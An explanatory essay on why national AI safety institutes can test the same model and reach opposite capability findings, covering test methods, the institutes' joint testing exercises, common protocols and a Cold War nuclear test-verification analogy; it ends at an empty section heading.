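# When national AI safety institutes disagree about what a model can do

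## How two institutes can test one model and reach opposite findings

Several governments run institutes that test the most advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. The institutes look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Each institute then states what it concludes the model can do, which is called its capability finding. Two institutes can test the same model and reach opposite findings, with one concluding that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold and the other that it has not. An international body that relies on both institutes must then respond, even if it only announces that it will take no action.

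### The institutes and their Network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It has evaluated more than 30 models, and four large developers now give it access to new models before release, according to an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). It cannot impose a decision on a company or a government. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Since June 2025, CAISI's task has been to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

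Two institutes can only reach conflicting findings if both can test the model, and not all institutes get access before release. When Anthropic judged in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, CEPA reports. Within a week, UK AISI published a warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had been secure until then. Disagreements about unreleased models are therefore most likely to be between a British and an American institute. Once a model is on the market, almost any institute can test it.

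Ten of these institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formed in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name, and its own new role as coordinator, in the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, so a member could also disagree with an institute outside the Network.

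The Network's members work together to compare methods. They ran a pilot joint test in 2024, and in July 2026 they finished a first guidance document for evaluators, which UK AISI introduced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The British and American governments describe the Network's remit as shared measurement science, which includes no power to rule on a model or to choose between two members' findings. The members are not neutral judges either. NIST states that CAISI will use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

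No other international body appears to have gained the missing power by early December 2026, though governments moved in that direction during the year. In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Neither the United States nor China signed. The proposal leaves open who would determine that a model has crossed a threshold, which has to happen before the institution could convene states.

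In November, nine companies and the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan but not the United States, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable", and they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This would make disagreements easier to see but would not give anyone the authority to resolve them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A separate group of 29 countries signed a treaty in July to establish an intergovernmental body in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). It is unclear how much power that body will have over model testing.

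The European Commission has the nearest thing to a ruling power above the level of a single state. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a risk about which the Commission's evaluation has raised serious concern. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that recall was for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission is itself a tester, and its powers apply only to the EU market. If it found a model dangerous and CAISI did not, it could act in Europe under Article 93, but that would not resolve the disagreement.

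### From a test to a finding

In an invented case, two competent and honest institutes, A and B, test the same model on its skill at attacking computer systems. A scores the model at 62% and B scores it at 40%. Their governments have agreed on a threshold, meaning a level of capability at which an agreed consequence follows, and have set it at 50% on this kind of test. A therefore reports that the model has crossed the threshold, while B reports that it has not.

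Each institute makes choices that affect its findings, and the two may not even be testing the same version of the model. A developer may send one institute an early version and the other the version it plans to sell. The later version may have had safety training that makes it refuse to carry out attacks. An institute that counts refusals as failures will then give it a low score, even though it is as skilled as the early version. Results also depend on the test settings, especially how long the model may reason before it answers.

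The results also depend on the test set, the collection of tasks. B's tasks may be harder than A's. Even if both institutes draw from the same pool of tasks, a small sample leaves room for luck. For a score $p$ on $n$ tasks, with one attempt at each, the usual 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 50 tasks, A's 62% has a margin of 13 points and B's 40% has a margin of 14, so A's range runs from roughly 49% to 75% and B's from 26% to 54%. Both ranges include the 50% threshold, so neither institute can rule out that the model's true score is on the other side of it. But luck alone would produce a gap of at least 22 points between two such tests only about 3% of the time, so something other than luck probably separates the results. With 100 tasks each and the same scores, both ranges would just barely exclude 50%.

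Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and it is where two careful institutes can differ most without either making a mistake. It includes the wording of the instructions, the scaffold and the token budget. The scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and take many steps, so that it can run a command, read the result and try something else. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that runs out of budget halfway through an attack fails the task, however well it was doing. Suppose institutes A and B each set the model 100 tasks, and B's budget runs out on 22 that the model would have completed with a larger one. The budget alone would then account for a gap of 22 percentage points between their results.

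The Network's members agree that how much help a model should get in testing depends on the evaluation's objective. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which UK AISI published in February 2026, says evaluators should estimate performance realistically, which can mean the best the model can do or what it does in expected everyday use. So A may have built an elaborate scaffold to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, while B ran it roughly as an ordinary customer would. In that case 62% and 40% are both correct, but they measure different things, and comparing both with the same 50% threshold is misleading.

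Differences in scoring can also produce different results. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record about 40%. An institute that allows two attempts and counts a success on either will record up to $1-(1-0.4)^2$, or 64%, which is more than enough to account for the dispute. The gain is smaller when tasks vary in difficulty, as real tasks do. A model that always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 60 gains nothing from a second attempt. Institutes can also differ on whether to give partial credit for an attack that gets into a network but fails to reach its target. UK AISI says the Network's July guidance covers both scoring criteria and inference settings, which govern how a model produces its output, as matters to watch if evaluations are to be comparable.

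A score on a set of tasks doesn't by itself show what a model could do in the world. To get from "solved 62% of the tasks" to "could break into a defended company network", an institute has to argue that the tasks resemble such a network in the ways that matter. They may not, because the test might have had no human defenders watching for intruders, or every task might have had a known solution, which real targets don't always have. UK AISI records that the Network's members agree that evaluators who make claims about real-world effects should explicitly state their justifications and uncertainties. But the members left open whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Two institutes could therefore follow everything the Network has agreed on and still reach different findings from the same score.

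The last step is to compare the result with the threshold, and much depends on how governments have written it. If the threshold is a score, as in the invented case, whoever chose 50% has already decided that this score indicates danger, and the institutes only need to report a number. If the threshold is a description, such as "can attack a defended network without human help", each institute has to judge after the test whether its results meet that description, while its government waits for the answer.

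### Three kinds of conflict

A and B disagree about the model's score, and more testing can settle that. The institutes can swap their tasks, scaffolds and budgets and run the model again, changing one thing at a time until their scores match. If B's score rises to 60% when B uses A's scaffold, the scaffold explains the gap. The institutes may still disagree about what the score means, because B can reply that no realistic attacker would have such a scaffold.

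A conflict of inference can also arise by itself. Suppose both institutes score the model at 60% and the threshold is the description about defended networks. A concludes that a model this good at the test tasks could do what the description says. B objects that nobody was defending the test machines. More testing may help if someone can build a test with live defenders and both institutes say beforehand what result would change their minds. It may also not help, because nobody can run the real event to check the test against it, so some of the disagreement will be about how much evidence is enough.

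The third kind of conflict is over thresholds. Both institutes score the model at 60% and agree on what the score means, but A's government has set its threshold at 50% and B's at 70%. A reports that the model has crossed the threshold, B reports that it has not, and both reports are accurate. A more precise score would not resolve the conflict, because the governments differ in how much risk they will accept. In particular, they differ in how they weigh false alarms (finding that a safe model has crossed the threshold) against misses (finding that a dangerous model has not). A government that worries more about misses will set a lower threshold. Governments can negotiate over where the threshold should be, but they can't determine it by measurement.

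All three conflicts look alike from the outside because each produces two official reports with opposite findings. A real dispute may well combine them. If an international body mistakes a disagreement about thresholds for one about scores, it will spend months on new tests that cannot resolve it.

### What hangs on the finding

At present, an institute's finding mostly informs other people's decisions. That would change under an agreement with a capability trigger, a rule that halts or restricts a model's training or release once it crosses a threshold. In the invented case, A's finding would trigger the rule and B's would not. Stopping a model wrongly would delay the developer, lose it money, and deprive everyone else of any good the model would have done in the meantime. Releasing one wrongly may be impossible to undo, most clearly if it is an open-weight model, because no one can recall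 its parameters once people have downloaded them.

Few people have written about this exact dispute, so some of the ideas have to come from older fields such as nuclear, chemical, food and medicines regulation. There are five possible responses. The two institutes could plan and run a new test together. Governments could agree on the test before anyone needs it, down to the scaffold and the token budget, so that there is less to argue about afterwards. A neutral panel, or the international body itself, could hear both institutes and decide. A rule set in advance could determine which finding counts, for example that the more alarming one holds until further evidence overturns it. Or the international body could let both findings stand, publish the reasons for each, and leave every government to act on the one it believes.

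## The case for testing the model again together

A model is a file of numbers. If two institutes run the same file with the same settings on the same tasks, their scores should differ only because of random sampling. So if one institute gets 62% and the other gets 40%, and random sampling can't explain the gap, they must have done something differently. The difference will usually show up in their code or in their logs, the saved records of everything the model read and wrote during the test. On this view, most conflicts between institutes come from differences in procedure, and the sensible response is a joint re-test, in which both institutes plan and run a second test together until they can explain the gap.

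Institutes can run an identical model again as often as they can pay for it, an advantage few sciences have. Two hospitals that get opposite results for a drug, for example, have tried it on different patients, and neither can go back and treat the other's patients from the start. Governments should also find a joint re-test easier to accept than a ruling, because neither gives up any authority. And a team that has reproduced the other side's score itself can't easily keep calling that score a mistake.

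Nobody seems to have proposed joint re-testing as a formal procedure for handling conflicts between national findings. The closest thing in AI policy is the three joint exercises that members of the Network have run to find out how much their results differ and why.

### What the joint exercises found about method

In October and November 2024, the British and Singaporean institutes and CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model will make something up. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages, and only the American team ran it. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network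 of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the teams knew GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for the model but wanted to study the process of testing together. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded each choice they made.

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points, with Singapore's the lowest at 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes: they had set different limits on the tokens the model could use for reasoning, and they had parsed its output differently. Parsing is the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text, and if the program searches the wrong part of the text, it marks a correct answer as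 wrong. Once the teams had aligned the token limits and the parsing, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom.

If a government had set a threshold at 93% on this test, Singapore would have reported that the model hadn't crossed it, while the other two institutes would have reported that it had. They would have disagreed only because of a few lines of code and a token limit.

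On SQuAD2.0, by contrast, the teams' scores stayed apart. They used an F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gives. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. Singapore's team gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. The American team gave no examples, but asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The teams had varied their prompts on purpose, so there was no bug to fix, and the members reported a range of scores across the strategies.

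The explanation is also less precise than the one for GSM8K. The American prompt differed from the British one in two ways, so the published scores don't show how much of the 9.4-point gap came from the reasoning and how much from the instructions. Even with a perfect explanation, an international body would have to decide which prompt's score to compare with a threshold.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They also ran cybersecurity tasks on Mistral Large, and Australia, the United States and the European Commission were among those who helped analyse the results. This time they agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tasks beforehand and used one software platform, the British institute's Inspect. The International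 Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reported that this sped up the review and saved time the teams might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations.

The members had more trouble with scoring. They used a second model to grade the answers and then had people check the grades. The reviewers' grades differed from the model's in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Even within a single language, the reviewers' detailed guides left room for interpretation. Debugging can fix a program that misreads a number, but not a disagreement about whether an answer was harmful.

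The third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps. Every member of the Network took part except the United States. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two grading models in that half often disagreed with human reviewers about whether the agent had behaved safely, one in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, depending on the language.

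The other half is closer to what a joint re-test would involve. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). All three started from the same baseline, with ten attempts at each task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the same tools and the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each then changed one setting at a time, keeping the others fixed.

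Logs can suggest why a model failed, but to find out whether the suspected cause is the real one, the institutes have to change that one setting and run the model again. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. When the teams doubled the budget to 5 million tokens, the model solved almost nothing more, because it had been repeating itself without making progress. The *International joint testing exercise* cautions that a more capable model might make better use of a larger budget.

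Agreement between two teams can also mislead. The Intercode tasks contained faults. One task told the model to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test machines in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Two institutes that share a broken task will get the same low score and may take their agreement as proof that the model is weak. A joint re-test therefore has to check that every task can be solved.

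Even the summaries of this exercise conflict. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at high temperatures and that Model F barely changed, while UK AISI's shorter account reverses the two models. The detailed results support the longer report, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest temperature and the highest. The reversal is presumably a slip, but a team that relied on the shorter account would have adjusted the wrong model, which is a good reason to exchange raw logs instead of conclusions.

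None of the three exercises was meant to decide whether a model was dangerous, though institutes have since jointly assessed a newer model, Kimi K3. Nobody's product was at stake in the exercises, and every team wanted to find the cause of a gap, so a real dispute would be harder to resolve.

### How a joint re-test would work

The institutes first have to make sure they are testing the same model. With an open-weight model, each can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and they can check that the codes match. They also need to use the same quantization, the precision at which the computer stores the model's numbers. The pilot's teams listed it among the settings that can affect results.

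A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the institutes depend on the developer to freeze one version and give them both the same access to it, with the same safeguards on or off. If the developer refuses one institute access, that institute can't run the model. In the fraud half of the third exercise, however, Singapore ran the main tests, including those on a closed model, and sent the results to the other members to mark. So one institute's access may be enough, if the other trusts it to have run the tests it claims, or sends staff to watch.

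Next, the institutes exchange code and logs and look for simple errors. In the GSM8K case, this was enough. But many institutes keep their tasks secret, for good reasons. A detailed set of questions about making a pathogen is dangerous in itself. Published tasks can also end up in the data that developers use to train models, which is called contamination. A model may then score high only because it has seen the answers.

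The need to keep tasks secret is less of an obstacle than it looks. France shared an internal set of cybersecurity tasks with the Network for the second exercise, and the British institute ran all 13,000 prompts in it, ten times each. If tasks are too dangerous to send abroad, their owner can keep them on its own machines and let the other team come and run them there. A leak during the dispute wouldn't change the disputed model's score, because a frozen model can't learn from a test. It would make the tasks unreliable for testing later models, which might have trained on them. The institutes would then have to pay for a reserve of unused tasks, but only for future tests.

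A harder case is a model that saw A's tasks in training but not B's. A's score would then be too high, and both teams would reproduce it. To detect this, they would have to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as A's and see whether the score drops.

Before running new tests, the institutes register a plan that lists the tasks, the settings, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the results that would change their minds. B might write that if its own staff score at least 55% with A's method, it will accept that method explains most of the gap. Without such a plan, each team can keep adjusting its test until it gets the answer it prefers. The pilot led the Network's members to suggest registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. The two teams could also submit their results under seal, so that neither sees the other's before submitting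 its own. In the third exercise, the uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, which offers some guidance on how many attempts to plan.

Then the teams swap methods. A's team runs the model with its own method and with B's, and B's team does the same. "Method" here means the whole package of tasks, scaffold, token budget and scoring rules. In the invented case, suppose the scores come out like this:

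| | Team A runs it | Team B runs it |
|---|---|---|
| A's method | 62% | 60% |
| B's method | 41% | 40% |

To find the effect of the method, take the average score for each method and subtract:

$$\frac{62+60}{2}-\frac{41+40}{2}=61-40.5=20.5$$

For the effect of the team, do the same with the columns:

$$\frac{62+41}{2}-\frac{60+40}{2}=51.5-50=1.5$$

The two effects add up to 22 points, the gap between the institutes' original scores. If each of the four runs used 100 separate tasks with one attempt at each, both effects have a margin of error of about 10 points. The effect of the method is well outside that margin, while the effect of the team is indistinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that either team runs tests carelessly or with bias.

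However, the averages can hide a gap between teams that depends on the method. Suppose B's team had scored only 45% with A's method, and the other three scores were unchanged. The same calculation would attribute 13 points to method and 9 to team, but the teams would be 17 points apart with A's method and 1 point apart with B's. The most likely explanation would be that A's staff do something with their scaffold that they never wrote down, perhaps restarting the model when it gets stuck. To find out, B's team would need to sit with A's and watch them run the test.

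After a clean result like the one in the table, the institutes still have to find out which part of the method matters. With two versions each of the tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring rules, there are 16 combinations. Changing one part at a time from a common baseline, as the third exercise did, takes only five runs, but it will miss cases where two parts matter only together. For example, a better scaffold and a larger budget may help only when combined.

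The swap needs both institutes to take part, and nobody can force them to. The United States stayed out of the third exercise, but the members who did take part tested their models on a version of Cybench that its institute, CAISI, had built and published. In the same way, one institute can do half the swap alone if the other has published its method. Suppose B refuses to join but has published its method, and A's team runs it and gets 41%. Changing the method lowered A's score by 21 points, from 62%, and the two teams differ by only 1 point when they use the same method. Together, these differences account for all 22 points without B taking part. If B also keeps its method secret, A can only publish its own logs and invite another member of the Network to check them.

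### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute much like this one during the Cold War, and a joint test resolved part of it. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, they agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT. Both said they would observe the limit from 1976, although the treaty was not ratified until 1990. They would exchange data about their test sites only after ratification, so until then each side had to estimate the yield of the other's explosions from seismic waves. From 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests significantly over the limit, which the Soviet government firmly denied.

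*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how such an estimate works. Stations around the world record the seismic waves, and seismologists calculate a magnitude from the size of the first ones to arrive. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known yield. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger magnitude than an American one of the same yield. The Americans had already met this problem in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

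Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, set out a published formula for each site. With $m_b$ for the magnitude and $Y$ for the yield in kilotons, they are:

$$\text{Semipalatinsk: } m_b = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10}Y$$

$$\text{Nevada: } m_b = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10}Y$$

For a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.0, the Semipalatinsk formula gives $\log_{10}Y=(6.0-4.45)/0.75\approx2.07$, or about 117 kilotons, which is legal. The Nevada formula gives $(6.0-3.92)/0.81\approx2.57$, or about 370 kilotons, which is more than twice the limit. Two governments could therefore agree on the magnitude and still disagree about whether the test was legal. More seismic stations would not have resolved this, because they would only have measured the magnitude more precisely.

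By 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the Nevada formula needed a correction, but they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2 units of magnitude and argue that the right figure for Semipalatinsk was about 0.45.

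By these formulas, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who subtracts 0.4 before using the Nevada formula gets 150 kilotons, but one who subtracts only 0.2 gets about 264, which makes a legal test look like a serious violation. The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. Some American critics thought that even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had used it to count tests of around 300 kilotons as legal.

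Seismologists had several indirect ways to estimate the right correction, and Evernden and Marsh found that two separate ones agreed. But they lacked a set of Soviet explosions with known yields to calibrate against. As late as 1989, Ringdal and Marshall, in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, could find only one explosion at the main Soviet testing area whose yield had been discussed in the published literature. It dated from 1965, and they had to work out its yield, 111 kilotons, from the crater's size and the bomb's depth.

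In 1988 the American and Soviet governments agreed that each would measure one nuclear explosion at the other's test site from close by. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The Americans' method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the scientists could estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without knowing how well the deep rock carried seismic waves.

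The joint explosions confirmed that the difference between the two sites was real and about as large as seismologists had estimated from a distance, according to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter in a NATO volume on test ban monitoring. That conclusion assumes both yields were between 100 and 150 kilotons, as the experiment's rules required. The two governments then negotiated a new protocol that let each measure the other's tests of 50 kilotons or more at close range and record them at seismic stations on the other's territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment's success with bringing about ratification in December 1990.

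A single yield estimate based on magnitude could still be wrong by a factor of two. One explosion also did not calibrate the whole Soviet test site. Ringdal and Marshall found that magnitudes from its southwestern and northeastern parts differed by about 0.15 for explosions of similar size, which changes the estimated yield by almost 60% under the Semipalatinsk formula.

The close measurement had errors of its own. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140. A US official insisted that the true yield was clearly legal. CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30%, so he may well have been right, but Soviet officials had made the same kind of argument about their own tests for years.

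Outsiders couldn't check the results because the US government refused to release the Soviet data, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission. The US government also didn't withdraw its old accusations. In its 1990 report to Congress, it replaced the words "likely violation" with a statement that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit. Joint measurement could not have settled whether the United States should stop testing nuclear weapons altogether, and van der Vink and Paine think the argument over measurement was partly a cover for that political dispute.

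AI institutes are better off than the seismologists in one respect, because the disputed model still exists and can be tested again. Nobody could set off the Soviet bombs of the 1970s again to see how large they had been. But the seismologists could measure an explosion's size separately, using a cable placed beside the bomb, and AI institutes have no similarly direct way to measure what an attacker could do with a model. When A and B swap methods, they compare two indirect measurements. They may learn exactly why 62% and 40% differ without learning which score better predicts what an attacker could do. The nearest substitute for the cable would be a test against live defenders, which would be expensive and have errors of its own, as CORRTEX did.

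Joint testing would also take time. The joint explosions came about a decade after the first American protests, and the Network's pilot took up to two months with an open-weight model and easy public tests. Unless a rule sets how long a dispute may last and what happens to the model in the meantime, the developer may release it before the institutes finish.

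## The case for agreeing the test beforehand

Governments could avoid much of that delay by agreeing on the test before they have a model to disagree about. They would write a protocol that fixes each choice an institute makes between receiving a model and reporting a finding. If A and B both followed it, most of the differences they would have to track down in a joint re-test would never arise.

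It is also easier to agree on a test before anyone has results. Once A has scored a model at 62% and B has scored it at 40%, both know how each concession would affect their findings. If A accepts B's smaller token budget, its finding may reverse, so a technical argument about budgets becomes an argument about whether to restrict the model. A year earlier, nobody knows which model will be in dispute or which company will have built it. Governments do know that a larger budget tends to raise scores, so one that dislikes restrictions can push for a small budget from the start. But the same small budget would then apply when a rival country's model came up for testing.

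Choosing the method in advance also protects honest institutes from fooling themselves. Suppose a model's true score is 45%, the threshold is 50%, and an institute has five equally defensible sets of 100 tasks. If the institute names one set beforehand, the model has about an 18% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If it runs all five and then persuades itself that the set with the highest score is the most realistic, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 64%.

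*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register their methods before they start and explain any later changes. It cites medicine, where most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. Registration stops an institute from changing its own method to suit a result, but it doesn't make two institutes choose the same method, so A and B could each follow a registered plan and still report 62% and 40%.

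Chemical regulators have gone further. In 1981 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a binding decision on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and its rules for good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data. This prevents disputes about test results, but each regulator still sets its own threshold for when a chemical is too dangerous to sell.

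### What the institutes have agreed so far

The Network (NAAIMES) has begun to write down common methods, but it has not written a common test. Its fullest document is the guidance it finished in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance's firmest recommendation is that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, so that differences in scores come from the answers and not from the marking.

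The Network also wants evaluators to divide their tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. An institute that tunes its prompts on the tasks it reports will tend to get too high a score, because its prompts fit those particular tasks. But the split leaves few tasks for the final score. Out of 100, about 25 would remain, and a score of 55% would have a margin of error of almost 20 points. To report on 100 tasks, an institute would need about 400, unless it tuned on a smaller share, which the guidance permits when the pool is large.

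The Network is much less strict about how the model produces its answers. Evaluators may choose their own prompts and settings, as long as they document them, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, and the second model's score would then reveal little about what it can do. But NAAIMES intends these results for comparisons between models, versions or dates, whereas A and B need a comparison between evaluators. If they choose different prompts or settings, both could follow the guidance fully and still get different scores from the same model.

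The guidance wouldn't cover their dispute anyway. A test of hacking skill is usually a test of an agent, and the Network left agents out because scaffolds and test machines raise problems of their own. It also left out how to interpret results, which is where thresholds apply. The Network wrote the document for third-party evaluators, and it binds neither them nor the Network's own members. The closest thing to an obligation that it mentions is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires reproducible evaluations but applies only to developers who sign it. UK AISI expects the Network's next set of best practices to pay particular attention to agents.

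The members' February consensus is looser still, and NIST called it "preliminary". They agreed that other evaluators should, in principle, be able to repeat an evaluation, and that results need uncertainty estimates. UK AISI records that they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or how much of a method evaluators should disclose. The disagreement about disclosure matters more here, because one institute can't repeat a test that another won't describe. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as biological and cyber datasets.

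Much of the July guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's January 2026 draft of practices for automated benchmark tests. The practices run from defining an objective to reporting results with suitable caveats, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents them as voluntary. The Network was still citing the draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of attempts at each task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for repeated runs to be a requirement, because an agent that succeeds at a task once often fails the next time under identical conditions.

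CAISI has continued to add to its guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task compared with, say, an internet search. "SI" stands for superintelligence. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term instead of "AI". NIST now writes CAISSI for CAISI.

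In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but didn't disclose the document or the metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Without those details, other governments can't match their tests to the framework.

### What a common protocol would have to fix

For A and B to reach the same finding about the same model, their governments would have to agree on at least nine matters. For most of these, the Network's guidance is that evaluators should record what they chose, but it does not specify what to choose.

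| | What the governments would have to fix | What the Network's guidance asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and serving | One frozen version, at the same numerical precision, with the same access | A record of the version, the provider and any known serving details |
| Test set | The same tasks, after a check that each one is solvable | An existing test that suits the purpose |
| Scaffold | The same software and tools, or the same time to build them | Nothing specific, because agent tests are out of scope |
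| Token budget | A number of tokens per attempt and a level of reasoning effort | A reasoning effort that suits the purpose, with a record of it |
| Number of attempts | How many, and whether the best, the average or the majority counts | Several attempts, with a record of the method |
| Scoring | The same criteria, grader and rules on partial credit | The same criteria and graders every time |
| Refusals | Whether the safeguards are on, and whether a refusal counts as a failure | A record of whether the safeguards are on, with a reason |
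| Threshold | A score, or a description and someone to judge whether the model meets it | Nothing, because interpretation is out of scope |
| Margin of error | How to calculate it, and what to report if it includes the threshold | Some measure of uncertainty |

The test set is probably the easiest of these to share. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Two governments could adopt the same benchmark and still disagree because of a difference in any of the other eight rows.

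Scaffolds are harder to agree on beforehand. If the protocol requires both institutes to use the same scaffold software, their scores will be comparable, but they will understate the abilities of any model that works badly with it. Governments could instead give both institutes the same practice tasks and the same number of staff hours to build the best scaffold they can. That would be fairer to an unusual model, but the scores would depend partly on how good each institute's staff are.

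The way an institute counts refusals can decide its finding. Suppose a model refuses 20 tasks out of 100 and solves 48 of the other 80. It scores 48% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the institute leaves them out, which puts it below the 50% threshold in one case and above it in the other. The governments would also have to say whether they are testing the bare model or the finished product, which includes the developer's filters. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing finished products as well, since those are what people use. The bare model matters more for a dangerous capability, at least if someone could steal it or remove the filters.

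Institutes can calculate the margin of error in two ways that lead to different findings. Suppose a model always solves 55 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 45. If A only wants to know how the model does on these 100 tasks, repeating the test gives 55% every time, so A can report a margin of zero and find that the model has crossed the threshold. If B treats the tasks as a sample of all the tasks an attacker might face, the margin is about 10 points. The range of 45% to 65% includes the threshold, so B reports that it can't tell whether the model has crossed it.

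B's way is better for judging danger, because no attacker will be limited to the test tasks. Even then, two institutes with identical test answers could report different margins of error if they use different statistical models. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with a technique that accounts for how tasks vary in difficulty. In many cases, this technique measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

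### How measurement laboratories compare their results

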